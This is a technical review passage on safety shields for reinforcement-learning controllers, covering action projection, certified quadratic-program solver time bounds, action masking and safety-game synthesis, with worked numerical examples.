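Suppose the constraint is aᵀu ≥ b, with a = (1, 2) and b = 2.5, and the agent proposes u₀ = (1, 0). Then aᵀu₀ = 1, which is 1.5 below b. Dividing 1.5 by ‖a‖² = 5 gives 0.3, so the shield adds 0.3 × (1, 2) and executes (1.3, 0.6), which satisfies the constraint with equality because 1.3 + 1.2 = 2.5. For a d-dimensional action, the formula takes about 3d multiplications and one division.

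Now suppose both motors accept only values between 0 and 1. Cutting the first entry to 1 gives (1, 0.6), which reaches only 2.2 and is unsafe. The second entry must increase to make up the difference, so the correct projection is (1, 0.75).

The method in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) solves this type of problem exactly in a limited number of steps. It first checks whether a solution exists by setting every motor to the limit that makes aᵀu largest. In the example this gives u = (1, 1) and aᵀu = 3, so a solution exists for any b up to 3.

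If a solution exists, the algorithm searches over a single number λ instead of d action dimensions. For each λ, it shifts the proposal by λa and clips each entry to its limits. As λ increases from zero, aᵀu never decreases, and its slope changes only when a motor reaches or leaves a limit. In the example, the first motor is at its limit from the start. The second is at 2λ and contributes 4λ to aᵀu, so aᵀu = 1 + 4λ. This reaches 2.5 at λ = 0.375, where the second motor is at 0.75.

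Each motor can leave one limit and reach the other at most once, so the slope changes at no more than 2d breakpoints. Sorting them takes O(d log d) comparisons, and going through them takes O(d) operations. If the proposal already respects the limits, no motor has to leave a limit, and there are at most d breakpoints.

Clipping the proposal to its limits before finding the closest safe action can change the answer. If b = 1 and the agent proposes (−1, 0), the closest safe action is (0, 0.5). Clipping the proposal to (0, 0) first gives (0.2, 0.4), which is further from the original proposal.

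Autenrieb and colleagues also give a second algorithm for proposals within the limits. It applies the closed-form correction, sets every motor that would exceed its limit to that limit, and spreads the remaining correction over the others. In the example, the first pass gives (1.3, 0.6) and the second gives (1, 0.75). A motor set to its limit never has to be released, so the algorithm needs at most d passes and O(d²) operations in total. With several safety constraints, a solver may have to release such a motor, and this bound no longer holds.

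In random tests with 4, 8, 16 and 32 inputs, the first algorithm processed at most 5, 10, 20 and 39 breakpoints, compared with bounds of 8, 16, 32 and 64. In a separate simulation, a pilot commanded an aircraft with four control surfaces to exceed its angle-of-attack limit of 0.24 radians. The angle reached about 0.41 radians without the shield, but stayed within the limit at every recorded step with it. The surfaces could move only 0.02 radians per control period, but such rate limits only narrow the range of each input, so the same algorithm applies.

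These results don't depend on a solver's convergence tolerance, which makes the amount of computation predictable. However, they apply only to a single safety constraint, and Autenrieb and colleagues point out that a bound on the number of operations is not yet a worst-case execution time.

### Formulas for several constraints

*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) extends the closed form to any number of constraints. For each set of active constraints, it gives a formula for the projected action that is valid throughout the region of states where that set is active.

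Finding the right region is difficult because the number of possible sets of active constraints grows combinatorially with m, but testing whether a particular formula still applies is easy. The shield computes a multiplier for each active constraint, which measures how strongly the constraint pushes the action away from the proposal. The formula gives the projected action if no multiplier is negative and the action it produces satisfies all other constraints.

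In the two-motor example, the safety constraint and the first motor's upper limit are active. If the next proposal is (1, 0.1), both multipliers are 0.325, so the shield can execute (1, 0.75) again. If the proposal is (0.2, 0.5), the multiplier of the motor limit is −0.675. The negative value means that this limit should not be active, so the shield must find another active set. The correct action is (0.5, 1), with the second motor at its limit.

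Mestres and colleagues therefore keep using one formula until the test fails, and only then call a QP solver. This saves the most computation when the active constraints rarely change. A reinforcement learning agent that explores with large random changes might leave the region often. The slowest step still includes the failed test and a full solver call. The method also assumes that the QP has a solution at every state of interest and that its active constraints are linearly independent.

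One paper gives two reasons to avoid using a quadratic programming (QP) solver. In aircraft, engineers would have to certify the solver for all flight conditions. In training, many simulated environments run in parallel, often on GPUs, and solving a QP for every action becomes too slow. A fixed formula suits both cases better, but designers can derive one by hand only when there are few constraints.

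### Obstacles and nonlinear dynamics

The polynomial bound requires linear inequalities that must all hold at once. An obstacle breaks this condition even if the dynamics are linear. To stay outside a rectangular obstacle, a robot must be to the left of it, to the right, in front or behind. Each alternative is a linear inequality, but only one has to hold. The midpoint between a safe position on the left and one on the right may lie inside the obstacle, so the safe set is not convex.

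Kochdumper and colleagues handle such alternatives with binary variables. Each part of the predicted motion that might hit an obstacle gets one variable per face of that obstacle. The solver must set exactly one of these variables to 1, which selects the inequality that the action has to satisfy. With ten possible collisions and four faces per obstacle, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Each further possible collision multiplies this number by four.

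Solvers usually avoid testing every combination of the binary variables. They fix some of the variables, compute a lower bound on the distance for all combinations that share those values, and discard these combinations if they have already found a safe action closer than that bound. This often saves a lot of time, but in the worst case it excludes very few combinations.

According to Liberti (2019), proving that a problem is hard is very easy once it includes variables restricted to 0 and 1. These variables can represent true or false statements, so the condition "x or y is true, or z is false" becomes x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1. Deciding whether a set of such conditions can all hold is the satisfiability problem, the first problem shown to be NP-complete. Mixed-integer projection therefore has no polynomial bound in general unless P = NP, although it may be easy for particular obstacle layouts.

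Nonlinear dynamics cause a different difficulty. If two inputs multiply each other in the equations of motion, the inequalities contain their product and can bend the boundary of the safe set inwards. The running example by Kochdumper and colleagues combines both problems. Its unsafe region has two faces, and for inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the action must satisfy at least one of two polynomial inequalities. The second is

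2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3

The proposal (0.3, 0) gives about 0.72 on the left-hand side and also violates the first inequality, so it is unsafe. The action (0, 0.2) gives −0.35 and is safe. Finding the closest safe action requires solving a mixed-integer quadratic program with polynomial constraints, which involves both products of inputs and binary choices.

More general nonlinear functions can make the problem undecidable, not just NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. Liberti reviews proofs of this for some optimisation problems with sines or with unbounded integers. Problems with polynomial inequalities in continuous variables are decidable, and they remain so with binary variables, which add only finitely many cases. Kochdumper and colleagues enclose the dynamics in polynomials, so an algorithm can always solve their problem in principle.

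Several simplifications can save time but give up some safe actions. Enclosing the curved reachable set in an ordinary zonotope removes the products of inputs. Also measuring distance by the sum of absolute differences turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. Experiments on a small racing car kept the squared distance, and the solver took 0.14 seconds on average.

Another simplification merges similar constraints, which also reduces the number of binary variables. For example, 1.2α₁ + 0.6α₁α₂ ≤ 0.1 can replace both 1.1α₁ + 0.7α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3 and 1.3α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3. The new limit is lower because it must cover the differences between the coefficients. The action (0.2, 0) satisfies both original constraints but violates the merged one, since 0.24 is greater than 0.1.

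A designer can remove the binary variables by keeping only the largest convex part of the safe set. With linear constraints, this restores the polynomial bound. But the shield might then make the robot pass an obstacle on the left even when the agent's proposed action would have taken it safely past on the right.

### Planning over a horizon

A shield based on predictive control looks for a sequence of H actions that keeps every predicted state safe and puts the last one in a terminal set. Of the sequences that do this, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal. It needs no barrier function. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the future states and actions are all variables of the optimisation problem, which gives it H(N + d) variables in total.

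If the dynamics and constraints are linear, this is still a convex QP. The distance depends only on the first action, so Q has many zero eigenvalues but no negative ones. The later actions may not be unique, so some solvers need a small additional penalty on them. With nonlinear dynamics, the equations that link successive states are nonlinear, and the problem is generally no longer convex.

A drone with 12 state dimensions and four motors has 320 variables at H = 20. A solver that ignores the structure of the problem needs on the order of 320³ operations to solve each linear system. But each predicted state depends directly only on the state and action one step earlier, so most entries in the system's matrix are zero. A solver can use this to work through the horizon one step at a time, which takes about H(N + d)³ operations.

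Alternatively, the solver can use the linear dynamics to express every state in terms of the actions. This leaves only Hd variables (80 in the example), but the matrix has few zeros. Ignoring constant factors, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Growth | H = 20 | H = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables, structure ignored | H³(N + d)³ | 32.8 million | 262 million |
| Actions only | H³d³ | 512,000 | 4.1 million |
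| All variables, step by step | H(N + d)³ | 82,000 | 164,000 |

For this drone, eliminating the states saves operations only for horizons shorter than about eight steps. For longer horizons, working step by step takes fewer operations, and doubling the horizon only doubles them. These figures are for one linear system, and the number of iterations can also rise with the horizon because each step adds constraints.

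Linear predictive control also lets a designer do some of the calculations offline. In Arnström and Axehill's formulation, the current state affects only the linear part of the objective and the right-hand sides of the constraints, so the matrices stay the same. In a CBF projection, the coefficients a generally change with the state, and the shield has to recompute them in every control period.

### When the solver finds no action

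A solver may find no safe action because none exists. If a car has a wall ahead and a truck close behind, one constraint might require u ≤ −0.5 and the other u ≥ 0, and no acceleration u satisfies both. Motor limits also leave no solution when b exceeds the largest value of aᵀu that the motors can reach. Autenrieb and colleagues stress that a CBF constraint that has a solution now may not have one later.

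Projection also tends to bring the machine into states with few safe actions. Each corrected action lies on the boundary of the verified set. Krasowski and colleagues observed that this often leaves a smaller set at the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row can make it very small. For example, if the agent in the car proposes to accelerate, projection makes the car coast, which leaves only full braking at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary, which would move the action further from the proposal but leave more room for error.

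With so little room, rounding errors can make the solver fail. Autenrieb and colleagues generated 1,920 solvable problems, many of them at or very near the limit of what the motors could achieve. MATLAB's interior-point solver failed on seven, all near this limit, while the breakpoint algorithm solved every one. It also identified all 640 problems that had no solution. Some of the breakpoint algorithm's results still violated the safety constraint by up to 5.6 × 10⁻¹², which is negligible for most machines but means that the computed action isn't strictly verified.

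The paper therefore proposes a separate check with interval arithmetic, which rounds outwards at every operation so that the true value lies between two computed bounds. The check can confirm that an action is safe or that no safe action exists, but very close to the limit it may be unable to do either. In that case, the shield can test the action that maximises aᵀu. In the two-motor example, this action is (1, 1), which exceeds the requirement by 0.5 but is further from the agent's proposal than necessary.

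Rounding can also prevent a solver from finishing. Arnström and Axehill warn that an active-set method in single precision may keep returning to the same guesses. Safeguards against such cycles add work to every iteration. Suitable tolerances are often enough to prevent the cycles, but they depend on the problem, and a designer can't choose them in advance for a large class of problems.

If the solver fails, a predictive shield can fall back on its previous solution. If the solver previously found 20 actions that lead to the terminal set, and the machine has executed the first, the other 19 still lead there. Krasowski and colleagues describe how the shield follows this stored plan until the solver succeeds again or the machine reaches the terminal set. A CBF shield has no such plan, so it needs a failsafe controller that can take over from the current state.

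A fallback also lets the designer limit the time spent on optimisation. In a control period of 20 milliseconds, the shield could stop the solver after 15 and execute the next action of the stored plan. An exponential worst case then can't delay the machine, but it can make the shield depart from the agent's proposals more often. The limit doesn't cover the time needed to build the constraints.

Some solvers produce a usable action even when the shield stops them early. A primal interior-point method that starts from a safe action stays inside the safe set, so its latest result is safe even if it isn't yet the closest safe action to the one the agent proposed. A dual active-set method typically satisfies all the constraints only when it finishes, so the shield usually can't use its intermediate results.

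The stored plan is safe only if it allowed for every disturbance that has occurred since. Moving obstacles are especially difficult because the terminal set can change with time. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include them in predictive projection while still guaranteeing that a safe action always exists.

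## Proven time limits for quadratic-program solvers

The polynomial bound for convex quadratic programs is too loose to show that a solver will meet a deadline. A certificate is a more specific guarantee that a given solver will reach a stated accuracy within a known number of iterations for every problem in a given family. If the operations per iteration and the time per operation also have known limits, the certificate gives a time limit.

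Most solvers let the user cap the number of iterations. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, call this a "cheating" approach to certification because a capped solver's answers can vary in accuracy. In a projection shield, an inaccurate answer may be unsafe, so a cap requires a fallback action. Wu and colleagues require that, before the deadline, a certified solver either return a solution of the promised accuracy or report that none exists.

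### Tracing an active-set solver in advance

At every iteration, an active-set solver revises its guess at the active constraints, called the working set. Arnström and Axehill (2020), in *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming*, show how to compute the largest number of iterations that a particular linear controller can require. They consider problems of the form

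minimise ½xᵀQx + (f + Fθ)ᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b + Wθ

The parameter θ contains everything that changes between control periods, such as the measured state, while the matrices stay fixed. In a projection shield, θ can also include the agent's proposed action, which affects only the linear part of the objective.

For a fixed working set, the solver's trial solution and its multipliers are linear functions of θ plus a constant. The solver determines its next working set by comparing such quantities, for example to find the most violated constraint. Each comparison therefore divides the possible values of θ along a flat boundary, though some active-set methods also produce quadratic boundaries. The certification method runs one iteration for all values of θ at once, splits them into regions wherever the next working set would differ, and repeats this for each region until the solver has finished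 in every region. All values of θ in a final region lead to the same sequence of working sets, so the longest sequence gives the exact worst-case number of iterations.

In the earlier example of two motors with the constraint u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ b, suppose that b depends on the state and lies between 0 and 3. The agent proposes (0.8, 0), and the solver starts with an empty working set, so its first trial solution is the proposal itself. If b ≤ 0.8, the solver stops after one iteration. Otherwise it adds the safety constraint, which gives u₁ = 0.8 + (b − 0.8)/5. If b ≤ 1.8, this satisfies the motor limit u₁ ≤ 1, and the solver stops after two iterations. For larger b, the solver also adds the motor limit and finishes with (1, (b − 1)/2) after three iterations. No state with this proposal can therefore require more than three.

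The method would fail if the coefficients 1 and 2 also changed with the state. The correction to the proposal contains the factor a/‖a‖², which is not linear in a, so the regions would no longer have such simple boundaries. The method therefore does not work for most CBF shields, but it does work for predictive shields with a linear model and fixed constraints.

The certificate also applies only to the initial working set the designer computed it for. If the solver starts from the previous period's active constraints, the designer has to analyse every working set it might start from.

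### Allowing for rounding errors

The analysis assumes exact arithmetic. Near a boundary between two regions, a rounding error can make the solver follow the other region's sequence of iterations. The solver may then need more iterations than the certified number, or even cycle forever when that number is finite.

In *Lift, Partition, and Project*, Arnström and Axehill treat the error as an additional unknown with a known bound. At each iteration, they extend the parameter space by the possible errors, split the extended space according to the solver's choices, and project the regions back onto the original parameters θ. Without this projection, the number of dimensions would increase at every iteration.

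The projected regions can overlap. In the two-motor example, if the error in u₁ is at most e, the solver may need either two or three iterations whenever b is within 5e of 1.8, so the designer has to allow for three. If the error bounds are correct, the method finds exactly the paths that the solver could take with errors within those bounds. A designer can therefore use it to choose tolerances for a specific controller and prove in advance that they are sufficient.

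### From iterations to processor cycles

Two solvers with the same number of iterations can take different amounts of time, depending on the code, the compiler and the processor. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) therefore measures the time of one problem from each region on the processor that will control the machine. If the working set alone determines which instructions the program executes and which memory addresses it uses, every other problem in the region takes exactly the same time. The slowest run then gives the worst-case execution time, even though θ can take infinitely many values.

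They tested this on a controller that balances a pendulum on a moving cart. With a horizon of 10 steps, the problem has 10 variables, 20 constraints and 8 parameters. The analysis took 14 seconds on a computer and found 89,149 regions. Running one problem from each region on a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 core took another 627 seconds. The slowest problem needed 136,809 processor cycles, or about 1.6 milliseconds at 84 MHz (the paper gives the clock rate as 84 GHz, evidently a misprint). They also ran a million random problems, and each took exactly the predicted number of cycles.

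For comparison, the commercial tool aiT, which derives a time limit from the program code and a model of the processor, gave a limit of 5.7 million cycles, about 40 times the true worst case. At 84 MHz, this is 68 milliseconds. A designer relying on this limit with a 20-millisecond control period would have rejected the solver, even though it never needs more than 1.6 milliseconds.

The offline work grows much faster than the online time. Arnström and colleagues reduce the offline work by skipping any sequence of working sets that begins a longer one, since the shorter sequence can't take more time.

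| Horizon | Regions | Problems run | Offline time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,003 | 900 | 6 seconds | 48,543 cycles |
| 10 | 89,149 | 52,637 | 6.4 minutes | 136,809 cycles |
| 14 | 1,543,888 | 1,020,459 | 2.7 hours | 322,566 cycles |

Between horizons 6 and 14, the worst case grows less than sevenfold, while the number of regions grows about 770-fold. The regions take up no memory on the machine, unlike in explicit predictive control, which stores a solution for every region and looks up the right one online.

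The result depends on the solver running without interruption and on the processor starting each solve in a known state, so the program empties the instruction cache first. Arnström and colleagues also had to rewrite parts of the solver, because even a search for the smallest entry in a list can execute different instructions depending on the order of the entries. A designer who changes the compiler settings has to repeat the runs but can keep the same regions.

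### A fixed number of iterations for any data

EIQP, the solver by Wu and colleagues, has a proven time limit that depends only on the size of the problem and the required accuracy. The limit therefore holds even if every coefficient changes from one control period to the next, as in a CBF shield.

EIQP is an interior-point method. The fastest proven methods of this type usually need a starting point that strictly satisfies every constraint, and finding one can require solving a linear program first. EIQP avoids this by adding two unknowns, τ and κ, to the optimality conditions. The solver can then start with every unknown equal to 1. When it finishes, τ is larger than κ if the original problem has a solution, and smaller if it has none.

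After rescaling, the initial optimality gap is m + 1, and the error in the equations is at most that large. Each iteration multiplies both by exactly 1 − 0.414213/√(m + 1). The solver therefore reaches accuracy ε after

log((m + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(m + 1))

iterations, rounded up. The number 0.414213 is just below √2 − 1, the limit up to which the proof guarantees that all the unknowns stay positive. The count m includes motor limits. If an action has no lower limit, EIQP has to split it into a positive and a negative part, which adds two constraints.

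For m = 20 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the numerator is log(21,000,000) ≈ 16.86. In the denominator, 0.414213/√21 ≈ 0.0904, and −log(1 − 0.0904) ≈ 0.0947. The ratio is just under 178, so EIQP performs 178 iterations on every problem of this size, however far the proposal is from the safe set. Tightening ε to 10⁻⁸ raises the number to 227.

Each EIQP iteration solves a system of m + 1 linear equations, which takes about ⅔(m + 1)³ operations, where m is the number of constraints. With 20 constraints, the total is about 1.1 million operations, or 1.1 milliseconds at a billion operations per second. With 80 constraints, EIQP needs 387 iterations and about 137 milliseconds.

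Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this system to a smaller one, as other interior-point methods do, but found the result too inaccurate in the last iterations. For the earlier zonotope with 31,008 half-spaces, EIQP would need about 10,300 iterations of 20 trillion operations each, which would take more than six years on the same processor.

Wu and colleagues tested EIQP on a car that must keep its distance from a slower car ahead, using a CBF constraint. On a desktop computer, EIQP took 0.065 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008, while MATLAB's active-set solver took 0.297 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.252. The researchers conclude that EIQP's execution time is certified to be below 0.075 milliseconds on this computer, but they proved only the number of iterations and measured the time. The time varied even though the amount of arithmetic was fixed. The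 linear solver also reorders rows depending on the data, which can change how it uses memory. A strict time limit would still require analyzing the processor.

Wu and colleagues tested EIQP on random problems with contradictory constraints, which have no solution. EIQP detected that all of them were unsolvable. MATLAB's solver missed many, and the widely used solver OSQP missed some even when allowed 500,000 iterations.

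A solution within tolerance can still be slightly unsafe. In a predictive controller for an F-16 aircraft, EIQP finished within the 50-millisecond control period, taking 8.7 milliseconds for a horizon of 10 steps and 47.6 for 20. At 20 steps, however, the controller violated its constraints by 0.0009 on average, even with ε = 10⁻⁸. The tolerance applies to the rescaled problem, so the error in the original units can be larger. A shield can allow for this error by tightening its constraints slightly, or it can test the final action against all m inequalities, which takes only about md multiplications.

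### Reducing the growth rate

For a problem with n variables, these certified interior-point methods take about √n iterations of about n³ operations each, so the total grows as n^3.5. Wu and Braatz (2025) reduce this to n³ in *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* by reusing work from earlier iterations.

Successive systems differ only on the diagonal of the matrix, usually only slightly. The algorithm stores the matrix's inverse and updates it for a diagonal entry only when one of the values behind that entry has changed by more than about 15 per cent. Each update takes about n² operations, and Wu and Braatz prove that the total number of updates grows no faster than n.

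The algorithm has large constant factors. For 40 variables and ε = 10⁻⁶, it takes 1,672 iterations and up to 11,060 updates, while an earlier certified method by the same researchers takes 202 iterations. In their comparison with an n^3.5 version of the algorithm, the new version was faster only with about 100 variables or more, where it ran three to four times as fast.

The algorithm also requires a problem whose only constraints are upper and lower limits on each variable. Wu and Braatz can convert any other strictly convex QP into this form, with one variable for each original constraint, but the constraints then become soft, meaning that the solver may violate them for a weighted penalty. In their example, an aircraft starts with its angle of attack far outside the permitted range, so the original problem has no solution. Solving the converted problem still gives a control action, and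 the angle returns to the range. The computation took 11 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control period.

With soft constraints, the solver returns an action even when no safe one exists, so the shield must check that the action is safe before executing it.

### Certified solvers and faster uncertified ones

Wu, Che and colleagues acknowledged in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (October 2025) that their certified solvers were "still not practically competitive". The certified times were typically longer than the times taken by the best uncertified solvers. Many of those uncertified solvers use Mehrotra's method, which usually needs fewer than 50 iterations but has no proof of convergence and can fail on some problems.

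The new algorithm also handles only constraints that set upper and lower limits on each variable. In each iteration, a predictor step moves directly towards the solution, as far as the proof allows, and a corrector step then moves back towards the path along which convergence is guaranteed. Unlike EIQP, it stops as soon as it reaches the required accuracy.

On a 40-variable problem from controlling a simulated wave, the new algorithm took about 29 iterations on average, compared with 202 for the earlier method. The time fell from 3.4 to 0.66 milliseconds. This speed-up is about fivefold, smaller than the sevenfold drop in iterations, because each iteration of the new algorithm solves two linear systems instead of one. For the same reason, it is still slower than Mehrotra's method.

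However, the new algorithm has a longer guaranteed worst case. The paper reports a limit of 271 iterations for this problem, although its formula gives 343. At the measured time per iteration, these limits correspond to between 6 and 8 milliseconds, compared with 3.4 for the older method. The new algorithm would still speed up training in simulation, where the average time matters, but a designer who has to guarantee a deadline would need to reserve about twice as much time as with the older method.

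### Exact limits or changing data

The pendulum controller allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of certificate, because it has 20 constraints, as does the example with m = 20. EIQP would take about 1.1 million operations for every solve. Even at one operation per cycle, that is about eight times the active-set solver's worst case of 136,809 cycles.

The active-set certificate is therefore the better choice when the model is linear, the constraint matrix is fixed, and the designer has time for the offline analysis. The designer must repeat the analysis if the model changes. EIQP needs no offline analysis, and its iteration count stays valid when the shield recomputes the model or the barrier gradient in every control period. For a single CBF constraint with motor limits, the breakpoint algorithm also has a limit that holds for any data, and it requires far fewer operations.

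## Masking: the cost of checking every action

Masking a finite set of actions needs no optimisation solver. It checks each action once per control period, so the designer knows the number of checks in advance and can easily analyse whether they will finish by the deadline. However, a machine with several motors can have millions of actions to check.

### The masking algorithm

In each control period, the shield first calls the safety function φ for every action, which takes |A| × c if one check takes time c. It then draws an action from the renormalised policy

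π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / P(s)

where P(s) is the total probability that the original policy gives to verified safe actions. Renormalising takes about three operations per action. With 121 actions and a check of 1 millisecond, this adds less than a microsecond to 121 milliseconds of checking.

Training can require further masks. Q-learning updates its estimate of each action's value using the best action in the next state. Krasowski and colleagues restrict this choice to verified safe actions, so the program also needs the next state's mask. If it learns from batches of 32 stored steps and recomputes the masks each time, every update takes 32 × |A| checks. Storing the mask with each step avoids these repeated checks and takes only 121 bits per mask for 121 actions.

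A mask doesn't have to include every safe action, so a shield that is short of time could check some actions and reject the rest. But Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent can't learn properly if the shield can verify only one or a few actions, because the agent can't try the others to find the best one.

### Why "linear in |A|" can mislead

Masking time grows linearly with the number of actions, |A|, but |A| can grow exponentially with the number of motors. If a designer divides the range of each of d motors into k levels, every combination of levels is a separate action. There are then k^d actions, and masking takes k^d × c, where c is the time to check one action.

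Suppose each motor has 11 levels, one check takes 1 millisecond, and the control period is 20 milliseconds.

| Action dimensions | Checks | One core | Eight ideal cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| 2 | 121 | 121 ms | 16 ms |
| 3 | 1,331 | 1.3 s | 0.17 s |
| 6 | 1,771,561 | 29.5 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

With two dimensions, a single core takes six times as long as the deadline allows. Eight cores finish in 16 rounds and leave 4 milliseconds for the policy and everything else. This assumes that the cores never wait for each other or for memory and that every check takes exactly 1 millisecond. If one check in the last round took 6 milliseconds, the mask would miss the deadline.

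With six dimensions, the shield would need 88,579 ideal cores to meet the deadline, and each further dimension would multiply this number by 11. Using fewer levels per motor reduces the number of actions to check, but three levels still give 729 actions in six dimensions. Coarse levels can also make the agent perform worse. Krasowski and colleagues describe a driving experiment by Wang in which an agent using masking with only three actions reached the goal less often than one using continuous projection. They suggest that the small number of actions may explain the difference.

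The checks can also share some work, as in the reachability method by Kochdumper and colleagues, which computes one set for all actions. If the shared part takes 5 milliseconds and checking each action then takes 1 microsecond, masking 121 actions takes about 5.1 milliseconds. Masking 1,771,561 actions still takes about 1.8 seconds.

The same growth occurs when a shield must check the joint actions of several agents. Two robots may each be able to enter a free cell safely, but not at the same time, so checking each robot's action separately is not enough. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and ten have almost 9.8 million.

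### Computing the mask offline with a safety game

If the states and actions are finite, the designer can compute every mask before the machine starts. One way is to solve a safety game, in which one player chooses the machine's actions and the other chooses how the environment responds. The first player wins if the machine never enters an unsafe state. A winning strategy for that player keeps the machine safe even if the environment responds in the worst possible way every time.

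*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after it opens or closes.

One automaton encodes these rules by recording how long the valve has been open or closed. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can change. The game combines every state of the first with every state of the second.

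All combinations in which the machine has broken a rule become a single error state. Those in which the water has behaved in a way that the abstraction excludes become a single "paradise" state, which counts as a win because the shield has to work only if the abstraction is correct. The resulting game has 602 states, which fits six valve conditions (open or closed, for one second, two seconds, or three or more) at 100 water levels, plus the two merged states.

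The solver works backwards from the error state. If the level is 1 litre and the valve must stay closed for one more second, the tank may run dry, so this state is losing. A level of 2 litres with two more seconds to wait is also losing, because it can lead to the first state. Closing the valve at 3 litres can lead to the second state, so the shield forbids it. Closing at 4 litres is safe, because at least 1 litre remains when the valve can open again.

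Opening the valve can raise the level by 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield forbids it above 93 litres. The solver repeats such steps until it finds no more losing states. The mask for each remaining state contains every action that can't lead to a losing state. For the water tank, synthesis took less than a second on a desktop computer.

The solver can find the losing states in linear time, as Koenighofer and colleagues noted, if it keeps a count of the actions that still seem safe in each state. When a state turns out to be losing, the solver goes through the transitions that lead to it, removes the actions that cause those transitions, and lowers the counts. A state whose count reaches zero is losing too. The solver handles each transition only once.

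The table covers only finitely many states, so for a continuous system the designer has to group states together, and an action passes only if it is safe in every state of the group. The table can also become too large. With a million states and the 1,771,561 actions of the six-dimensional example, it takes about 220 gigabytes even at one bit per entry.

In TempestPy, the software from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the stored risk of a state-action pair is the probability of reaching an unsafe state, for example within 15 steps, if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The mask permits actions whose risk is below a threshold, such as 5 per cent, which the designer can change without solving the model again. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the mask permits only the least risky actions. With a threshold above zero, the mask can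 accept unsafe actions, which the definition of φ rules out.

### Why the game grows exponentially

As in model checking, every additional variable multiplies the number of states. Without the two merged states, one water tank has 600 states, two have 360,000, and three have 216 million. The number of joint valve settings also doubles with each tank. Synthesis therefore takes time exponential in the number of tanks, even though it is linear in the size of the model.

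The rules also contribute to this growth. Without the three-second rule, the shield wouldn't need to track how long the valve has been in its current position, and about 100 states would be enough. Each additional rule that depends on past events can multiply the number of states again.

A designer can often leave out variables that don't affect safety. For a delivery drone, Koenighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the destination as examples. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car whose state consists of its position and heading, but their shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall, and it took two seconds to synthesise. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

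Variables that do affect safety can sometimes go into separate games. If two tanks have independent water supplies, two shields with 602 states each are enough. But if both tanks depend on a pump that can fill only one at a time, each shield could let its tank run almost empty, and the pump couldn't then refill both in time.

### Checking actions in order of preference

A shield can find a safe action without computing the whole mask. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent provide a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first one that passes and chooses another safe action only if the whole list fails. If the list contains a safe action, an agent that always prefers its highest-ranked safe action takes the same action as it would with full masking.

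This also works for a policy that chooses at random. The shield can draw an action from the original policy π, check it, and draw again if it fails. The first action to pass follows exactly the same distribution as the masked policy π_m, and finding it takes 1/P(s) checks on average. In the earlier car example with five accelerations, the safe ones had a total probability of 0.4, so this takes 2.5 checks on average instead of five. If a policy over 1,771,561 actions gives 90 per cent of its probability to safe ones, the average is 1.1 checks.

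The shield no longer has a short worst-case running time. With P(s) = 0.4 and time for 18 checks, all 18 draws fail about once in 10,000 steps. At 50 steps a second, this would happen about every three minutes if the car stayed in such states. When all the draws fail, the shield needs a safe action from another source, such as a stored table or a backup controller.

It also leaves P(s) unknown. Learning algorithms that adjust the policy's probabilities directly may need π_m(a | s) for the executed action, and computing it exactly requires the full mask. P(s) can be estimated from the failed and successful draws, but the estimate is noisy.

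In a grid world with 15 × 9 cells, Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents that proposed one action at each step with agents that proposed a list of three. Only the agent that proposed three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the optimal path. An agent that proposes three actions can learn about up to four in one step, because it can also learn about the action that the shield substitutes.

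Krasowski and colleagues describe a related method by Shao and co-workers for continuous actions. If the agent's proposed action fails the safety check, the shield samples n other actions near it and executes the closest one that passes. This takes at most n + 1 checks, regardless of the number of action dimensions, but the samples may miss the safe actions, in which case the shield has to use a failsafe action.

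### Factored shields for several agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) starts with one central shield for all agents in a grid world, but this could be computed for at most two agents on the paper's maps. The paper's factored method divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield that handles only the agents inside that block.

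An agent can move from one block to another only if both shields allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is. The shields already account for this, so an agent that has to stay can't collide with another moving into its cell.

The block size limits the size of the game. In a block of 3 × 3 cells, each of two agents is either in one of the nine cells or outside the block, which gives 100 combinations of positions, however large the map is. A central shield for four agents on a map with 100 cells would have to cover 100 million combinations. The number of shields grows only with the area of the map, but the game for each block still grows exponentially with the number of agents the block can hold.

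In two navigation tasks with four agents, the factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without a shield, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. The reported synthesis time was less than two minutes for every shield in the experiments. These shields correct actions after the agents choose them, but a mask could use the same solved games.

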